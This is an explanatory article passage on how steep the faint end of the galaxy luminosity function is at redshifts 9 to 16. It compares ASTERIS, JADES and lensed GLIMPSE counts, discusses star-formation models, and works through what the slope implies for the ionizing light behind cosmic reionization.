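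Cosmic variance is the uncertainty in galaxy counts that arises because a small field may lie in an unusually crowded or empty region. Guo and colleagues put it at about 20%. Such a region mostly raises or lowers the counts at all brightnesses together, so cosmic variance affects Φ* more than the slope.

A realistic error is therefore at least 0.1 to 0.2, before allowing for impostors or the completeness test. With an error of 0.2, the slope of −2.45 is a little over two standard errors steeper than −2, and the slope of −2.28 is consistent with −2.

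### Earlier counts in the same field

Whitler and colleagues had already found steep slopes without denoising, −2.36 at z ≈ 10 and −2.23 at z ≈ 13, using 163 square arcminutes of JADES imaging that included the JOF. Their faintest bin at z ≈ 10 was centred at −17.4, where they could recover about 30% of galaxies in the deepest region. They also repeated the fit without any bins below 50% completeness, a test that Guo and colleagues do not report. The slope became slightly steeper, at −2.51, so the result did not depend on the largest corrections.

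The earlier fit, extended to magnitude −16.1, gives the same density as the ASTERIS fit: 0.018 galaxies per cubic megaparsec per magnitude. The ASTERIS fit has a steeper slope but a lower Φ*, and the two differences cancel at that magnitude. The new galaxies are therefore about as numerous as the older data implied. This agreement is encouraging, but the two studies share part of the sky, the selection rules and the value of M*, so they could contain the same errors.

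Another analysis of the JOF, by Robertson and colleagues, reached a lower count. Whitler and colleagues found three to four times as many galaxies at z ≈ 13 and magnitudes fainter than −19, and they suggest several reasons. The JOF is small and contains the exceptionally bright galaxy JADES-GS-z14-0, which raises the bright end of the luminosity function. Robertson and colleagues fitted a single smoothly evolving Schechter function, so a higher bright end favours a shallower slope. They also allowed for the chance that each source was nearby, whereas Whitler and colleagues accepted any source with a probability above 50% of being distant and then treated it as distant. Five faint JOF sources passed the looser rule but not the stricter one, and two of them fitted best at redshifts below 4 in the stricter analysis. ASTERIS uses the looser rule, so its density at z ≈ 13 could be too high for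 the same reason.

### Counts behind a gravitational lens

Gravitational lensing provides a test without a denoiser. A galaxy with M_UV = −16 at z = 9.5 would normally appear near magnitude 31.4. If a foreground cluster magnifies it threefold, it appears near magnitude 30.2, bright enough for GLIMPSE to detect with ordinary co-addition.

Chemerynska, Atek and colleagues (2025), in *The first GLIMPSE of the faint galaxy population at Cosmic Dawn*, used gravitational lensing by a galaxy cluster to find 105 candidate galaxies at z ≈ 9–15, some as faint as absolute magnitude −13. They estimated completeness by placing artificial galaxies behind a model of the cluster, so the estimate includes the lens's distortion. They fitted the luminosity function with a double power law, which falls less steeply than the Schechter function at the bright end, and found faint-end slopes close to −2.

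| Study | Redshift | Formula | Faint-end slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 9–12 | Schechter | −2.45 ± 0.03 |
| Whitler and colleagues | 8.5–12 | Schechter | −2.36 (+0.20, −0.18) |
| Whitler and colleagues | 8.5–12 | Double power law | −2.60 (+0.17, −0.19) |
| Chemerynska and colleagues | 8.5–9.5 | Double power law | −2.01 ± 0.20 |
| Guo and colleagues | 12–16 | Schechter | −2.28 ± 0.02 |
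| Whitler and colleagues | 12–16 | Schechter | −2.23 (+0.32, −0.30) |
| Whitler and colleagues | 12–16 | Double power law | −2.42 (+0.32, −0.31) |
| Chemerynska and colleagues | 11.5–15 | Double power law | −2.10 ± 0.19 |

The choice of formula doesn't explain the disagreement. Whitler and colleagues got a steeper slope with the double power law than with the Schechter function on the same data, so refitting the ASTERIS counts with the double power law would probably widen the gap.

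The densities can be compared without relying on either slope. At M_UV = −16.5, the ASTERIS fit gives 0.010 galaxies per cubic megaparsec per magnitude at z ≈ 9.5. Pooling the GLIMPSE bins at z ≈ 9 and 10 gives about 0.0035, a third as many. From −17.5 to −16.5, the pooled GLIMPSE density rises about 2.2-fold, while the ASTERIS fit rises 4-fold. Both differences are about two standard errors. At z ≈ 13, GLIMPSE is again lower by a factor of three, but equally so at both brightnesses, so the results there differ in the overall number of galaxies and not in the slope.

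Chemerynska and colleagues made a similar comparison with the JADES result. The double power law of Whitler and colleagues predicted about 65 galaxies near magnitude −16.5 in the GLIMPSE bin at z ≈ 10, and Chemerynska's team found five. But that bin may be unusually empty, since the team found 28 galaxies of the same brightness in the neighbouring bin at z ≈ 9.

The lensed counts are also uncertain. The survey volume is only 8,000 to 19,000 cubic megaparsecs, and the estimated cosmic variance is 34 to 50%. The redshifts come from brightness in different filters, not from spectra. Lensing also spreads a galaxy's light over a larger area, so if faint galaxies are bigger than the artificial ones used to correct for missed galaxies, the survey misses more than the correction assumes. The GLIMPSE result is evidence against the steep ASTERIS slope at z ≈ 9–10 but does not rule it out.

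Lensing observations at higher redshifts offer some support for a large faint population. *A Glimpse of the New Redshift Frontier Through Abell S1063* (2024) reports two candidates near z = 16 and a density of about 0.0003 galaxies per cubic megaparsec per magnitude at M_UV = −17, well above pre-Webb predictions. Guo and colleagues did not calculate a luminosity function for their four candidates beyond z = 16 because the sample was too small.

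### What an excess would change in the theories

Guo and colleagues conclude that there are more faint galaxies than two models predict. Other astronomers developed both models to explain the surprising number of bright early galaxies Webb has found.

One model proposes feedback-free starbursts. Young stars normally heat and expel the surrounding gas, limiting further star formation. Gas denser than about 3,000 particles per cubic centimetre can cool and collapse before this feedback takes effect, so a larger share of it becomes stars. The model applies this only to dark matter clumps, called halos, above a certain mass. It therefore adds mainly bright galaxies and predicts a relatively shallow faint-end slope. Whitler and colleagues found that it roughly matches their counts at z ≈ 13 and M_UV ≈ −21 but not at −18. An excess at −16 would mean that efficient star formation extended to smaller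 halos or that another process also operated there.

The other model assumes that early galaxies formed stars in bursts. A small galaxy can then shine brightly for a short time, and because small galaxies are so common, even a few of them add noticeably to the bright end. If brightness fluctuates by σ magnitudes and counts rise by a factor r per magnitude, the fluctuations multiply the count by

exp[(σ ln r)² / 2].

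For σ = 0.6, this raises the count by only 16% at the faint end, where r ≈ 2.5, but by a factor of 2.6 at the bright end if r ≈ 10 there. Bursts of that size could not explain a large excess near magnitude −16. That would require either stronger bursts in small galaxies or more star formation in them on average.

The paper also compares its results with UniverseMachine and THESAN, which both predate Webb. UniverseMachine assigns a star-formation history to each simulated halo and adjusts the assignments until the galaxies match observations. It could accommodate more faint galaxies by giving small halos more star formation, but that would not explain the excess. THESAN simulates gas, magnetic fields and ionizing radiation together. More faint galaxies would imply that its feedback suppresses star formation in small halos too strongly. The extra galaxies would also release more ionizing light,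 so the simulated universe would reionize earlier unless a smaller share of that light escaped.

Whether theory predicts too few faint galaxies depends on the survey. Chemerynska and colleagues found that the SPHINX simulations produce more faint galaxies than GLIMPSE observed. An older model, in which star formation simply follows the growth of halos, also predicts too many, with a slope that steepens to −3.5 by z = 16. Models with many small galaxies would fare better against the ASTERIS counts.

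### Light for reionization

The rate at which galaxies release ionizing photons into the surrounding gas is

ṅ = ρ_UV × ξ × f_esc,

where ρ_UV is the total ultraviolet light per unit volume, ξ is the number of ionizing photons per unit of that light, and f_esc is the fraction that escapes. The luminosity function determines only ρ_UV, and only if the faint end has a known limit. The table shows how much the total depends on that limit. Each entry is the total light divided by the light from galaxies brighter than −17, with M* fixed at −20.32.

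| Faintest galaxies included | Slope −2 | Slope −2.45 |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| −15 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| −13 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

ASTERIS is deep enough only for the first row of the table. If the slope found with ASTERIS continued to magnitude −13, galaxies would emit about three times as much light in total as with a slope of −2, and most of it would come from galaxies too faint for ASTERIS to detect.

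Whitler and colleagues calculated how steep slopes would affect reionization, assuming that 10% of ionizing photons escape and including galaxies as faint as magnitude −13. Reionization ended at z ≈ 5.2–5.4, close to the observed time, whether they used the steep JADES slopes or shallower ones. The steep slopes had more effect early on, when they ionized 5 to 10% of the hydrogen by z = 10. When the team doubled the escape fraction to 20%, reionization finished too early. If there were many faint galaxies at z > 9, only a limited share of their ionizing light could therefore have escaped.

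Astronomers have used gravitational lensing to measure fainter galaxies at later times, when reionization was nearly complete. *Tilting at the Turnover* (2026), another GLIMPSE analysis, finds that galaxies fainter than −17 supplied more than half of the ultraviolet light at z = 6 and at least 64% of the ionizing photons that star-forming galaxies produced. Faint galaxies can therefore produce most of the light even if the slope is shallower than −2.45. The magnitude at which the luminosity function turns over is less clear. According to *Observations of the First Galaxies in the Era of JWST* (2025), earlier lensing data at z ≈ 6 allow a turnover near −15, but the uncertainties are large at fainter magnitudes. If the turnover was at a similar brightness at z ≈ 9.5, the ASTERIS measurements end about one magnitude brighter than it.
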